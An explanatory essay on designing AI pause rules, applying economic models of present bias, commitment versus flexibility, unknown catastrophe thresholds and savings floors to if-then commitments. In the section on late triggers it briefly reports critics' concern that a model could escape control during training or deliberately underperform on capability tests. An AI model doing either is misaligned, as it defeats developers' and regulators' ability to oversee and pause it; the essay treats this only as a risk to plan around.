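# Commitment versus flexibility in AI pause rules when the dangerous capability level is unknown

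## Present bias, new information and the if-then pause

An AI pause rule is an advance commitment to stop or slow work on an AI system if a stated condition is met. AI companies have published such rules since 2023. The people who write them don't know how capable a system must become before it can cause a catastrophe. By the time the condition is met, the people running the project will know much more than the rule's writers did. They will also have more to lose by stopping, with a product nearly ready and competitors close behind. A strict rule keeps them from acting on what they have learned, but loosening it leaves the decision to people who lean towards going ahead.

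Economists call this problem commitment versus flexibility. They developed the theory for workers who save too little and governments that borrow too much. It assumes that decision-makers are biased towards the present and that new information arrives after the rule is written.

### Present bias

In standard economic theory, people discount the future at a constant rate. With a discount factor δ a little below 1, a benefit one period away counts for δ of its full value, a benefit two periods away for δ², and so on. Someone who discounts this way never drops a plan merely because its date has arrived, since moving one period closer scales all the plan's future costs and benefits by the same factor.

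Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), used the weights 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on, with β between 0 and 1, and called the pattern quasi-hyperbolic discounting. He took the formula from a 1968 model by Phelps and Pollak of how much one generation cares about the next. The factor β reduces the weight of every later period by the same proportion. With β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99, the values Laibson chose for his graph, the weights are 1, 0.594, 0.588, 0.582. So a benefit loses about 40 percent of its weight when it is delayed from now to the next period, and only 1 percent with each further period of delay.

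In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), O'Donoghue and Rabin called the underlying trait present bias. Their example is a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. In February virtually everyone prefers the seven hours, but when April 1 arrives, most people put the work off until April 15.

A pause has the same structure, because the loss comes before the benefit. Suppose a company loses 6 units of value in the year it pauses, and the pause prevents 8 units of harm the year after. Let β be ½ and, for simplicity, let δ be 1. *Intertemporal Choice Theory* (Laibson 2018) uses the same numbers for a person deciding whether to exercise.

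| When the company judges the pause | Cost of 6 | Benefit of 8 | Value of pausing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year ahead | weight ½ | weight ½ | −3 + 4 = +1 |
| On the day | weight 1 | weight ½ | −6 + 4 = −2 |

The pause looks worthwhile a year ahead but not on the day, although the company has learned nothing new about it. More generally, a pause with cost c and later benefit b looks worthwhile in advance whenever δb exceeds c, but on the day only if βδb exceeds c. In the example, the company would change its mind at any cost between 4 and 8. A company with β above ¾ would go through with the pause at a cost of 6.

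The outcome depends on whether the company foresees its own bias. If it doesn't, it calculates that pausing now is worth −2 and pausing next year is worth +1, so it postpones, and a year later it repeats the calculation. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that when the cost comes before the benefit, people who don't foresee their bias can lose heavily even if the bias is tiny. They also point out that only people who foresee the bias would want to limit their own future choices. A company that writes itself a pause rule for this reason must therefore already distrust its later judgement. A government-imposed rule doesn't require the company to foresee its bias.

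Governments, like people, may be present-biased. *Rising Government Debt* (Yared, 2018) reviews theories in which ageing populations, political polarization and electoral uncertainty make governments favour immediate goals. In these theories, each government wants to overspend now while hoping that later ones will be responsible. This helps to explain why 92 countries had fiscal rules (legal limits on deficits, spending or revenue) in 2015, up from 7 in 1990.

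The argument is weaker for AI companies, because some of what looks like present bias may be disregard for harm to outsiders. A company that ignores such harm will undervalue a pause both a year ahead and on the day, so its preference doesn't reverse and it has no reason to bind itself. Somebody else has to write the rule. The mathematics hardly changes, though. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2003) shows that people who disregard a benefit to their neighbours choose exactly as if they had a β below 1, compared with a planner who counts everybody. β can therefore represent the strength of the bias towards going ahead, whatever its source, although its value for an AI company is assumed rather than measured.

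### When commitment and flexibility conflict

Models of present bias treat one person as a series of selves, each in charge for a single period. Amador and colleagues need only two. The planner writes the rule in advance, without present bias. The decision-maker acts under the rule later, with better information but also with present bias. The two can be the same company before and after it has built a powerful model, or a legislature and the administration later bound by its law.

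Between the writing and the acting, the decision-maker learns something that bears on the choice. Economists call this private knowledge the decision-maker's type and write it as θ. In the savings problem a higher θ means a stronger case for consuming now, perhaps because of an illness in the family. For an AI developer it would mean a stronger case for proceeding now, perhaps because tests show the new model to be harmless. If c is consumption today and k is what remains for tomorrow, the decision-maker chooses c and k to make

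θU(c) + βW(k)

as large as possible, where U and W measure the value of consumption in each period. The planner wants the average of θU(c) + W(k) over all possible types to be as large as possible. The two agree about what θ means for the value of consuming now. They disagree only about the β in front of tomorrow.

The planner cannot pick c and k because she does not know θ. She can only rule out some combinations and let the decision-maker choose freely among the rest. In this theory, a rule is simply the set of combinations she permits. That set can range from a single option, which leaves no choice, to every combination the budget allows, which leaves complete freedom. Amador and colleagues apply the same idea to a constitution that limits government spending. Citizens choose which budgets to allow, and the government, which knows more about the need for public services but overvalues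 spending, picks one of them.

Adding uncertainty to the pause example shows why the problem becomes hard only when present bias is combined with new information. The pause still costs 6. Its benefit is now 14, 10 or 0, each equally likely, so the average is still 8. The planner wants to pause when the benefit is 14 (a net gain of 8) or 10 (a net gain of 4), but not when it is 0. That policy is worth 4 on average.

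A decision-maker with present bias and no new information knows only the average benefit of 8, counts it as 4, and never pauses because 4 is less than 6. Leaving the choice open is therefore worth 0 to the planner, while a flat order to pause is worth 2. The planner should remove the choice, since the decision-maker has no information to use. Amador and colleagues call this answer "simple but extreme".

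Without present bias (β = 1), a decision-maker who learns the true benefit pauses in exactly the cases the planner would choose, which is worth the full 4. The flat order is still worth only 2, because a third of the time it forces a pause that achieves nothing. The planner should therefore leave every option open in this case.

When present bias and new information are both present, neither freedom nor the flat order is good enough. A decision-maker with β = ½ pauses when the benefit is 14, since half of that is more than 6, but goes ahead when it is 10. Freedom is then worth about 2.7 (8/3), which is better than the flat order but well short of 4. If β is 0.4, even a benefit of 14 counts for only 5.6, so the decision-maker never pauses and the flat order is better.

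The trade-off between commitment and flexibility exists only because the decision-maker alone knows θ. If outsiders could observe the benefit and prove it, the planner could write "pause whenever the benefit is 10 or more" and get the full 4 without leaving any discretion or losing any information. Amador and colleagues make the same point about savings, where a contract that depended on verifiable facts would remove the temptation and still respond to new information.

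When the only decision is whether to pause, the planner has few sets of allowed actions to choose from. The planner has many more when the rule covers a quantity, such as how much to save or how fast to scale up a model. For example, the rule can set a minimum or maximum and leave the choice free within that limit. The best savings rule always includes a minimum, and under a condition on the distribution of types, that minimum is the only restriction needed.

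### The if-then commitment

AI developers have mostly tried tying the pause rule to facts about the model. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop this approach in 2023, defined such "if-then commitments" in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. A developer promises that if any of its models has a specified dangerous capability, X, the developer will have a specified set of mitigations, Y, in place for that model. If the mitigations are not ready in time, the developer delays deployment, or development itself, until they are.

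Karnofsky's worked example concerns weapons of mass destruction. Capability X is the ability to advise a malicious novice so well that the novice has a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The novice he pictures has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. Mitigations Y require the developer to offer the model only in ways that would reliably defeat a determined user's attempts to get such advice, and to store it so securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot do this should not deploy the model or even store it. Karnofsky expects that in practice this means pausing further development once there are warning signs that the capability is close.

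The pause is thus a fallback for when a dangerous capability has arrived, or is about to, before the safeguards are ready. A developer that builds its safeguards early enough never has to stop, which gives it a reason to start on them early. People also don't have to agree on when dangerous systems will appear. Someone who expects them next year and someone who expects them never can sign the same commitment, because the second person expects to do little more than some testing. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) describes the tests that go with such commitments as tripwires rather than forecasts, since they determine who acts and how without requiring a prediction of when.

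In the pause example, an if-then commitment is an attempt to write "pause whenever the benefit is 10 or more" into the rule. It works only to the extent that outsiders can check whether its condition has been met, and at present they can check little. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* reports that developers' published thresholds differ substantially and that there is no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that no standardised external audits exist and that public information about compliance is scarce. The developer runs most of the tests, interprets the results and knows how hard its staff tried to bring out the model's abilities. Much of the information the rule depends on is therefore private for now, so the conflict between commitment and flexibility returns.

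### Three meanings of "threshold"

In discussions of AI pauses, "threshold" can mean the point where danger begins, the test result that obliges a developer to act, or the limit in an economist's rule. These can be at quite different levels.

The danger level is the capability at which an AI system becomes able to cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows what that level is, and it depends on society's defences as well as on the AI system. Karnofsky notes in his primer for the Carnegie Endowment that tight controls on precursor materials or DNA synthesis might make a biological weapon infeasible even for someone with expert advice. Better defences like these would raise the danger level, and it could presumably fall again if they weakened.

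The trigger is the condition at which the rule requires a pause or stronger safeguards. It has to be measurable, such as a score on a test, but most tests are much easier than the task that causes concern. A model that cannot answer questions about biology is unlikely to guide a novice through making a weapon, but one that answers them well might not be able to either. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), Karnofsky proposes backing up the easy tests with "limit evals", the hardest tests that are practical to run, such as having the model walk an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed such a test might still not add to real-world risk, but there would be no practical way to find out, so he argues that the developer should then assume a strong possibility that the capability is present.

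Tests can also err by missing a dangerous capability. A model that fails a test might have passed with different prompts, further training or better tools, and Karnofsky doubts that anyone will ever be able to rule out a dangerous capability completely. He proposes a buffer, in which the developer acts when tests suggest that the capability is near, without waiting for proof that it has arrived. Setting the trigger below the best estimate of the danger level lowers the chance of acting too late but raises the chance of stopping unnecessarily. The width of the buffer is a matter of judgement, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that companies' published frameworks differ on it.

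A cutoff rule sets one limit, the cutoff, and leaves the decision-maker free to choose anything on the permitted side. A minimum savings rate is a cutoff. So is a cap on how far an AI firm may scale up its technology in a given period, a policy that *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) analyses. A cutoff can restrict the decision-maker's choices every day, whether or not any test has triggered an alarm.

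On a capability scale from 0 to 100, the danger level might be 70, though experts can say only that it lies between 50 and 95. A company might set its trigger at a test score of 45. A regulator might separately set a cutoff that forbids any developer to advance by more than 5 points a quarter. Raising the cutoff to 6 would let developers reach the trigger sooner, with less time to learn on the way, but it would not change the trigger or the danger level.

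## When to stop if the dangerous capability level is unknown

Whoever writes an if-then rule has to choose its trigger before anyone knows which capability level is dangerous. Environmental economists have worked for decades on a similar problem, in which some amount of pollution would set off a catastrophe but nobody knows how much. They usually treat the unknown point as random and start from a prior, a probability distribution over where it might lie. Nobody has a well-founded prior for AI, and some rules are designed to work without one, but the logic of stopping is easiest to follow if we assume a prior.

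### What a safe step reveals

Suppose capability is measured from 0 to 1, the danger level is equally likely to be anywhere on that scale (a uniform prior), and crossing it causes a catastrophe immediately. If a project reaches 0.5 without a catastrophe, the danger level must be higher than 0.5. The planner then treats it as equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.

Her next step is now more dangerous, even though her best estimate of the danger level has risen from 0.5 to 0.75. The first step of 0.1 had a 10 percent chance of crossing the danger level. A step of the same size has a 20 percent chance from 0.5 and a 50 percent chance from 0.8, because the same total probability is spread over a shorter remaining stretch of the scale.

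The hazard is the chance, per unit of further progress, of reaching the danger level, given that it hasn't been reached yet. At capability level q it equals f(q)/(1 − F(q)), where F(q) is the prior chance that the danger level lies below q and f(q) is the density at q. For a uniform prior between 0 and 1, the hazard is 1/(1 − q), which starts at 1 and rises without limit as q approaches 1. Liski and Salanié (2026) derive the stopping condition for a general model of this kind in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*. A little more progress is worthwhile as long as its gain per unit exceeds the hazard multiplied by the damage a catastrophe would do.

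### A worked example

This constructed example uses numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. The danger level is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Each unit of progress brings a benefit of 1 now. Crossing the danger level causes a loss of 0.9 later and ends all further progress.

The planner continues while 1 exceeds 0.9/(1 − q), so she stops at q = 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Calculating the expected value of the whole plan gives the same answer. A plan to stop at q has an expected gain of q − q²/2, which is less than q because a catastrophe may end progress early. Its expected loss is 0.9q. The difference, 0.1q − q²/2, is largest at q = 0.1.

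A decision-maker with β = 0.7 counts the immediate gains in full but the later loss as only 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. He therefore stops at 1 − 0.63 = 0.37, which raises the chance of crossing the danger level from 10 to 37 percent.

To the planner, stopping at 0.1 is worth 0.005, never starting is worth 0, and stopping at 0.37 is worth about −0.031. If she had to choose between a complete ban and leaving him free to decide when to stop, she would choose the ban. She would also choose it for any β below about 0.89, because he would then go past 0.2, and beyond that point her expected value is negative.

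As in the pause example, flexibility has no value until the decision-maker learns something useful. Here the decision-maker learns only that no catastrophe has happened so far, and the limit of 0.1 already accounts for that. But if safety research reduced the damage from 0.9 to 0.6, the planner would want to continue to 0.4. A fixed limit of 0.1 would then stop the project too early, while a decision-maker with no limit would continue to 0.58.

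A planner may take over a project that has already passed her preferred limit. Tsur and Zemel, in *Accounting for global warming risks* (1996), studied this problem for air pollution when the level that triggers the damage is unknown. They found that this uncertainty creates an interval of pollution levels at which it is best to stay put. Liski and Salanié prove a version of the result under weaker assumptions. Below the interval, the planner moves up to its lower end. Inside it, she stays where she is. Going further is too risky, and going back gives up benefits without making anything safer, since the present level has already proved harmless.

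In the worked example, a planner who inherits a project at 0.25 would hold it there. So a developer that exceeds a limit without causing a catastrophe no longer has a reason to return to the old limit, though it still has a reason to stop where it is. This assumes that a catastrophe would happen as soon as the project crossed the dangerous level.

*Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger 2014) puts an unknown threshold into a numerical model of the climate and the economy. The policymaker in the model learns about the threshold each period by watching how the climate responds. Crossing it changes how the climate behaves rather than imposing a fixed loss, so the harm depends on how policy then adapts. In the simulations, the policymaker still lets the temperature rise when tipping is possible, but reverses the rise sooner. The possibility of tipping lowers the optimal peak temperature by up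 to 0.5°C and raises the optimal carbon tax by an amount that grows over time.

### When there is no reason to stop partway

Whether it is best to stop in the middle of the scale depends on the shape of the prior. With a uniform prior, the hazard rises, so the gain from continuing outweighs the risk at first but not later. Other priors lead to very different recommendations, even with the same gain of 1 and loss of 0.9.

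If the hazard is constant at 1.3 on a scale with no upper end, each step of 0.1 has about a 12 percent chance of crossing the danger level, however far the project has come. A safe step therefore doesn't change the risk of the next one. For the planner, the expected loss per unit of progress is 1.3 × 0.9 = 1.17, which is more than the gain, so she never starts. The decision-maker with a moderate bias (β = 0.7) puts the loss at 0.82, which is less than the gain, and never stops.

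With a falling hazard, each safe step makes the next one safer. This would suit a planner who thinks the danger level is either close or very far away. Let the hazard be 2/(1 + q). The expected loss per unit of progress starts at 1.8 and falls below the gain of 1 once q passes 0.8. That makes 0.8 the worst place to stop, because the planner has then taken every step that loses on average and none that gains. She expects to lose about 0.18 if she stops there. If she never stops, she expects to gain 0.1, even though she is certain to cross the danger level eventually.

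Liski and Salanié assume that the hazard never falls, which is part of why their model recommends stopping partway. For AI, this assumption is reasonable if someone is sure that the danger lies below some particular capability, because the hazard has to rise as the project approaches that level. It is less natural if they think there may be no danger level. Two people can therefore agree about the gains and the damage but disagree about whether a trigger set partway makes sense. Stopping partway can also make sense under a constant hazard if the gains shrink, or the damage grows, as capability rises.

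### When nobody can tell whether the point has passed

An AI system might pass the danger level months or years before it causes a catastrophe. Liski and Salanié model such a delay. In their model, crossing the unknown threshold triggers a catastrophe that arrives after a random delay, and the planner sees nothing until then. They compare the planner to a skater on thin ice who may still have time to turn back after the first crack.

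Past steps may already have triggered a catastrophe that has not yet occurred. Liski and Salanié call the probability of this the legacy of the past. It is larger if progress was recent and fast, and it shrinks while the project is paused and no catastrophe occurs. If a developer in the worked example jumps to 0.1, and the delay averages one year, the legacy starts at 10 percent. It falls to about 4 percent after one year without a catastrophe and 1.5 percent after two. After a jump to 0.37, it starts at 37 percent and is still about 18 percent a year later. With delayed catastrophes, a pause therefore produces information, which it could not do when catastrophes were immediate.

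The planner's best response to a large legacy depends on whether she can still limit the damage. If she can, Liski and Salanié find that it may be best to retreat at first and then advance again as the danger of a delayed catastrophe fades. Their example is a strict early lockdown in a pandemic, followed by a phase in which infections may rise. If she can do little about the damage, a larger legacy makes her less cautious, because the catastrophe may be coming anyway and she wants the benefits before it arrives.

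The worked example reproduces this fatalism if the loss is 0.9 wherever the project stands and the delay is long enough for a developer to reach 1 before anything happens. The developer gains 1 and then loses 0.9, which leaves 0.1. Stopping early yields only 0.005, so even an unbiased planner goes all the way.

Much depends on whether an AI developer can withdraw a dangerous model. If the developer controls every copy, suspicion that the model has passed the danger level is a reason to pull back. Once copies have spread, pulling back achieves less, and the fatalistic argument for going ahead gets stronger. A decision-maker already biased towards going ahead would find that argument convenient, which is a reason to be careful about letting them judge it alone.

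The economists Louise Guillouet and David Martimort ask whether even an unbiased planner would stick to her own plan under this kind of uncertainty. In their models, crossing the unknown point permanently raises the chance of a catastrophe at any given time. Acting faster brings more benefit now, up to an ideal speed, but all progress counts towards the unknown point, and nobody can undo that progress.

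In *Precaution, Information and Time-Inconsistency*, Martimort and Guillouet (2020) first assume that the decision-maker knows at once when he has crossed the tipping point. He goes slowly beforehand and returns to full speed afterwards, since caution can no longer reduce the risk. His original plan remains the best one throughout, and a temporary cap on speed would only postpone the benefits. If he can't tell whether he has crossed, he is tempted to go faster than he had planned. A cap for a fixed period can then help, especially if the tipping point is unlikely to lie near the start, because he would otherwise begin too fast. The model has no β, so its reason for commitment doesn't depend on present bias.

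Their later work narrows the reason. *Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2024), a later version of their paper, shows that successive decision-makers can follow the best path if they can observe what their predecessors did, because they can then work out how likely it is that the point has already been passed. If they can't observe this, they are too cautious. *Institutional Design For Environmental Acts* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) is instead about officeholders who ignore the fact that the world has survived so far. Each one takes office with the same fixed belief about whether the point has already been passed, and early actions tend to be too bold.

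In that model, an early cap helps if officeholders are too ready to believe that the point has passed, provided the other place it might lie is either very near or very far. If they are too confident that it still lies ahead, the planner may do better with a minimum speed than a maximum. Lost information can therefore justify either a cap or a minimum speed. Guillouet and Martimort suggest that institutions would need blunt caps less if they passed information from one officeholder to the next. An AI developer could do some of this by recording when it trained and released each model and what has happened since.

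Pessimists go faster than optimists because they think they probably have nothing left to protect. A simulation in the newest version of *Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) illustrates this. The decision-maker starts out believing there is a 90 percent chance that the point has already passed. He begins at a speed of 1.85, close to the ideal of 2, whereas someone who knows that the point lies ahead begins at 0.59. As time goes by without a catastrophe, he realizes that he probably still has something to protect. By about time 5, he puts the chance that the point has passed at about 6 percent, and from then on he goes more slowly than the person who knew all along, until he reaches the last place where the point could be.

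### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

In the simplest model, a planner who stops at 0.1 stops forever, because nothing changes while she waits. A pause is useful only if knowledge or protection improves in the meantime. Pausing can also be risky. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates the danger of advancing to a stronger model (step hazard) from the danger of continuing to run the current one (state hazard). A pause removes the step hazard while it lasts, but the state hazard continues. A state hazard of 1 percent a month gives about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe over a year.

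Slowing down has a similar drawback. It spreads the same advances over more months, which leaves the total step hazard unchanged and adds to the state hazard. It therefore reduces overall risk only if the extra time allows enough safety research to outweigh the added hazard. In Gan's model, this research builds up knowledge that makes every later AI model less dangerous, but Gan points out that nobody has measured how much protection a month of it provides. The worked example includes only step hazard, so it makes stopping look better than it would if state hazard were counted.

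According to Gan, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) and Gans (2025) both study how to adopt a technology while society is still learning about its harms. The right pace depends on where the learning comes from. For example, suppose a technology has a 60 percent chance of being harmless, in which case full use gains 10 a year, and a 40 percent chance of being harmful, in which case full use does 30 of harm a year. Adopting it fully now has an expected value of −6 in the first year.

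If laboratory research will show within a year whether the technology is harmful, society should wait for it. But if only use can reveal the harm, society learns nothing by waiting and never adopts the technology. In that case, a one-year trial at a tenth of full scale is clearly worthwhile. The trial loses 0.6 on average, but if it reveals the answer, society can adopt the technology only when it is harmless, which is worth 6 a year on average.

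This works because a small trial does little harm and society can end it. Such a trial may not be possible when the danger level is unknown, since the direct way to find that level is to cross it. A developer can learn a lot about misuse and ordinary failures by releasing a moderately capable model, but not how much more capable a model would have to be to cause a catastrophe. The developer needs indirect evidence for that, such as Karnofsky's limit evals.

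### How wide a safety margin should be

In the worked example, the best estimate of the danger level is 0.5 and the planner stops at 0.1, so her safety margin, or buffer, is 0.4. It is this wide because the danger level could be almost anywhere. In the table, the range in which the danger level might lie narrows, while the best estimate stays at 0.5, the gain at 1 and the loss at 0.9.

| Danger level equally likely between | Planner stops at | Decision-maker (β = 0.7) stops at | Chance that he crosses it |
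|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 37% |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.27 | 21% |
| 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0% |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0% |

Better knowledge lets the planner go further with less risk. It also removes the disagreement once the range is narrow enough, because the hazard then jumps so sharply at the range's lower end that even the biased decision-maker stops there. In this example that happens when the range is no wider than 0.63, which is the loss as he counts it. Research that narrows the range can therefore partly substitute for a binding rule, at least if the decision-maker believes it. The zeros in the last column are also correct only if the range is right. If experts are overconfident and the true danger level is 0.2, everyone who trusts the last row will cross it.

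The margin also has to allow for jumps in capability, because a developer tests its models at intervals and each new model may be well ahead of the last. If capability rises by 0.08 between tests, a project required to stop at 0.1 will continue after the test at 0.08 and stop only at 0.16. The planner would do better to set the trigger at 0.08. If the first jump takes the project past 0.2, she would rather it had never started, and no trigger that relies on testing the finished model can help her. She would need to limit the size of the jump or forecast a model's abilities before training it.

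### The objection that the trigger fires too late

Critics of conditional pauses argue that if AI abilities can leap within a single generation of models, a test may detect the danger only when catastrophe is already close. The model might even escape its developer's control during training or testing, before any pause begins, or deliberately do badly on the tests. A wider margin helps with moderate leaps but does little about a model that hides its abilities. It also makes it harder to explain why the pause has not already been triggered. People who expect sudden leaps therefore tend to favour an unconditional pause, which amounts to the widest possible margin.

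Supporters of a conditional pause reply that waiting lets researchers study more capable models, which may be the best way to learn how to make them safe. Clearer evidence of danger may also persuade more people to accept a pause and keep it in place longer. This reply is stronger if capabilities advance in small steps. A late trigger gives up little safety if several tests fall between the first warning signs and the danger level, but nobody can guarantee that progress will be that gradual.

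A pause can also come too late because other developers catch up. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose estimates Gan uses, puts the leading country four to eight months ahead of its closest rival and expects the rival to need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. Others can reach the same capability with less computing power by using better algorithms, and people can improve models that are already public. In the worked example, a leader that stops at 0.1 lowers the chance of a catastrophe to 10 percent only if everyone else stops too. If a rival goes on to 0.37, the chance returns to 37 percent, unless the leader used the year to make that capability safer and the rival adopts the results.

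An unconditional pause by the leader alone has the same weakness. Regulators can reduce it by continuing to test every developer's strongest models during the pause, and by tightening the limits as cheaper methods appear. They could also order developers to withdraw models that outsiders have made more capable than intended. Withdrawal works only while the developer still controls the model, so a developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it run) before the trigger fires can never withdraw that model.

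## The minimum-savings result and how it is proved

One fixed limit was enough in the stopping problem because the decision-maker learned nothing that the planner hadn't already allowed for. Amador and colleagues (*Econometrica*, 2006) worked out the best rule for a person who privately learns something useful before deciding how much to save. Two of the paper's propositions later needed correcting.

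### The planner's problem

As before, the decision-maker maximizes θU(c) + βW(k), and the planner maximizes the average of θU(c) + W(k). Consumption today, c, and consumption tomorrow, k, both come out of an income y. Savings earn no interest, so c + k cannot exceed y. Extra consumption always adds to U and W, but by less and less.

The planner can only remove options, so she cannot pay anyone to save or move money from people with modest needs to people with urgent ones. Amador and colleagues leave out such transfers to keep commitment separate from insurance. They also note that people can often lock money away but may have no way to insure against a change in their own needs.

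She may, however, permit an option that wastes part of the income, so that c + k is less than y. This is called money burning, and it can be useful because a wasteful option tempts fewer of the people who don't need it.

Each type chooses one combination of c and k from whatever the planner permits. She can therefore work with a list that assigns one combination to each type, provided that no type prefers another type's combination to its own. Economists call this condition incentive compatibility.

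### Two types, then three

Suppose θ can take only two values. The problem is that the low type's present bias makes him want the larger immediate consumption that the planner intends for the high type.

An example in the working-paper version by Amador and colleagues has equally likely types of 0.8 and 1.2, an income of 1, and utility of −1/c today and −1/k tomorrow. The planner would like the low type to consume 0.47 today and the high type 0.52. How close she can get depends on β:

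- If β is at least 0.82, she can offer exactly those two combinations. The low type finds the high type's combination too lopsided to be worth taking.
- If β is between 0.67 and 0.82, he would take it. She has to make his own combination more attractive and the high type's more lopsided, so both consume more today than she would like. At β = 0.75 the best she can do is about 0.48 and 0.53. With complete freedom they would consume 0.51 and 0.56.
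- If β is below 0.67, which is the low θ divided by the high θ, keeping the types apart costs more than it is worth. She gives both of them 0.50 today and 0.50 tomorrow.

The planner allows less flexibility as the bias grows relative to the spread of the types. With three types, this pattern no longer holds. Any two neighbouring types may receive the same combination, and the best rule may burn money.

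*Supplement to "Commitment vs. Flexibility"* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) gives an example with the same utility functions, β = 0.7 and types of 0.8, 1 and 1.6. The low type is 0.7 times as likely as the high type. If the middle type has a 10 percent chance, the best rule gives that type about 0.542 today and 0.457 tomorrow, and wastes roughly a thousandth of his income. The waste discourages the low type from taking this combination, and the average loss is small because the middle type is rare.

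### From types to a formula

The general result allows θ to take any value between a lowest and a highest type. F(θ) is the share of types at or below θ, and f(θ) is the density at θ. In the running example here, θ is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, utility is logarithmic in both periods, income is 1 and β = 0.8.

Let u(θ) and w(θ) be the utility that type θ gets from consumption today and tomorrow, before the weights θ and β. Dividing his payoff by β doesn't change what he chooses, so his payoff can be written as

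V(θ) = (θ/β)u(θ) + w(θ).

Incentive compatibility implies that people with a stronger case for consuming today cannot consume less today, so u(θ) never falls as θ rises. It also implies that V(θ) rises at the rate u(θ)/β, because a slightly higher type could pick the same combination and would value today's consumption slightly more. Once the planner has chosen u for every type and w for the lowest type, these conditions determine w for every other type.

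Her own payoff from type θ is θu(θ) + w(θ). This equals V(θ) minus (1 − β)/β times θu(θ). In other words, she values what the decision-maker values, less a charge for consumption today. Averaging over all types gives

V(lowest type) + (1/β) ∫ (1 − G(θ)) u(θ) dθ, where G(θ) = F(θ) + θ(1 − β)f(θ).

1 − G(θ) measures the planner's net gain from letting type θ consume a little more today. The benefit is 1 − F(θ), the share of types above θ, because each of them gets a higher payoff when u(θ) rises. The cost is θ(1 − β)f(θ), which comes from overconsumption by type θ.

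The planner allows every option when there is no present bias, because G then equals F and the gain is never negative. Present bias makes the gain negative near the top of the range, where few higher types remain to benefit. In the running example, G(θ) = 1.2θ − 0.5, which exceeds 1 when θ > 1.25.

### Why the highest types make the same choice

A biased decision-maker of type θ ranks the options as the planner would if the true type were θ/β. With β = 0.8, a person of type 1.2 wants what the planner would choose for type 1.5. No one has a type above 1.5, so anyone above 1.2 wants more consumption today than the planner would choose for any type. If the planner offers these people different options, the higher types among them will only use the choice to consume still more, so she does better to give them all the same option.

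In fact she should start limiting choice below 1.2. Suppose she considers letting the types above some point t consume more than type t does. The effect on her payoff depends on the total of 1 − G over all types above t, which works out as

(1 − F(t)) × (βE[θ | θ ≥ t] − t).

Here E[θ | θ ≥ t] is the average type among those at or above t. When t is at least β times that average, the expression is zero or negative and the extra freedom does no good. The cutoff θp is the lowest type from which this holds all the way to the top. If it lies inside the range, it satisfies

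θp/β = E[θ | θ ≥ θp].

Everyone above θp makes the choice that type θp makes freely. Because type θp is biased, this is the choice the planner would make for type θp/β. Under the condition, θp/β equals the average type in the group, so the planner would set this same limit if she knew only that a person's type was θp or higher.

In the running example, the average type above θp is halfway between θp and 1.5. This gives θp = 1.5β/(2 − β), which is 1 when β = 0.8. The types from 1 to 1.5 average 1.25, and the planner would want a person of type 1.25 to save 1/(1 + 1.25) ≈ 0.44. A person of type 1 with β = 0.8 saves 0.8/(1 + 0.8) when left alone, which is also about 0.44. The rule therefore sets a minimum saving of about 0.44, and it binds half of all types.

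### How the floor changes with present bias

With logarithmic utility, a person who chooses freely saves β/(θ + β) of his income. In the table, the types are always evenly spread between 0.5 and 1.5, and only β varies. The last two columns show how far the planner's payoff falls short of what she could achieve if she could see θ, as a percentage of income.

| β | Savings floor | Types it binds | Highest type's savings without it | Loss with complete freedom | Loss with the floor |
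|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.42 | 27% | 0.38 | 0.14% | 0.11% |
| 0.8 | 0.44 | 50% | 0.35 | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 86% | 0.29 | 3.1% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 100% | 0.25 | 5.6% | 1.1% |

Fixing everyone's savings at 0.50 causes a 1.1 percent loss whatever β is. At β = 0.9, freedom is much better than fixed savings, and a floor improves on freedom only slightly. At β = 0.6, freedom is worse than fixed savings, and the floor removes about two thirds of the loss from freedom. At β = 0.5, the floor leaves no effective choice, because even the lowest type wouldn't save more than 0.50. A stronger bias doesn't raise the floor further.

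Stronger present bias lowers θp, which raises the floor. The limit then also applies to types with more moderate needs, so the group's average need is lower and the planner wants the group to save more. Amador and colleagues prove that this holds for other distributions and utility functions.

Even under the best floor, some people save the wrong amount. At β = 0.8, the floor forces a person of type 1.5 to save 0.44 when the planner would want him to save 0.40. Everyone whose type is below 1.25 still saves less than the planner would like. She accepts both errors because she can't tell these people apart.

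### When a floor is the whole rule

The argument so far concerns only the highest types. The planner might still want to restrict people below θp, perhaps by forbidding some intermediate amounts of saving or by burning money. Amador and colleagues show that she has no reason to if the distribution meets their Assumption A, which requires G(θ) to increase for all θ up to θp.

If the density is smooth, the assumption limits how steeply it can fall:

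θf′(θ)/f(θ) ≥ −(2 − β)/(1 − β).

At β = 0.8 the right-hand side is −6, so a 1 percent increase in θ may reduce the density by at most about 6 percent. At β = 0.5 the limit is about 3 percent. Any flat or rising density meets the condition, and as β approaches 1 nearly every density does. A plain floor is therefore most likely to be the best rule when the bias is mild.

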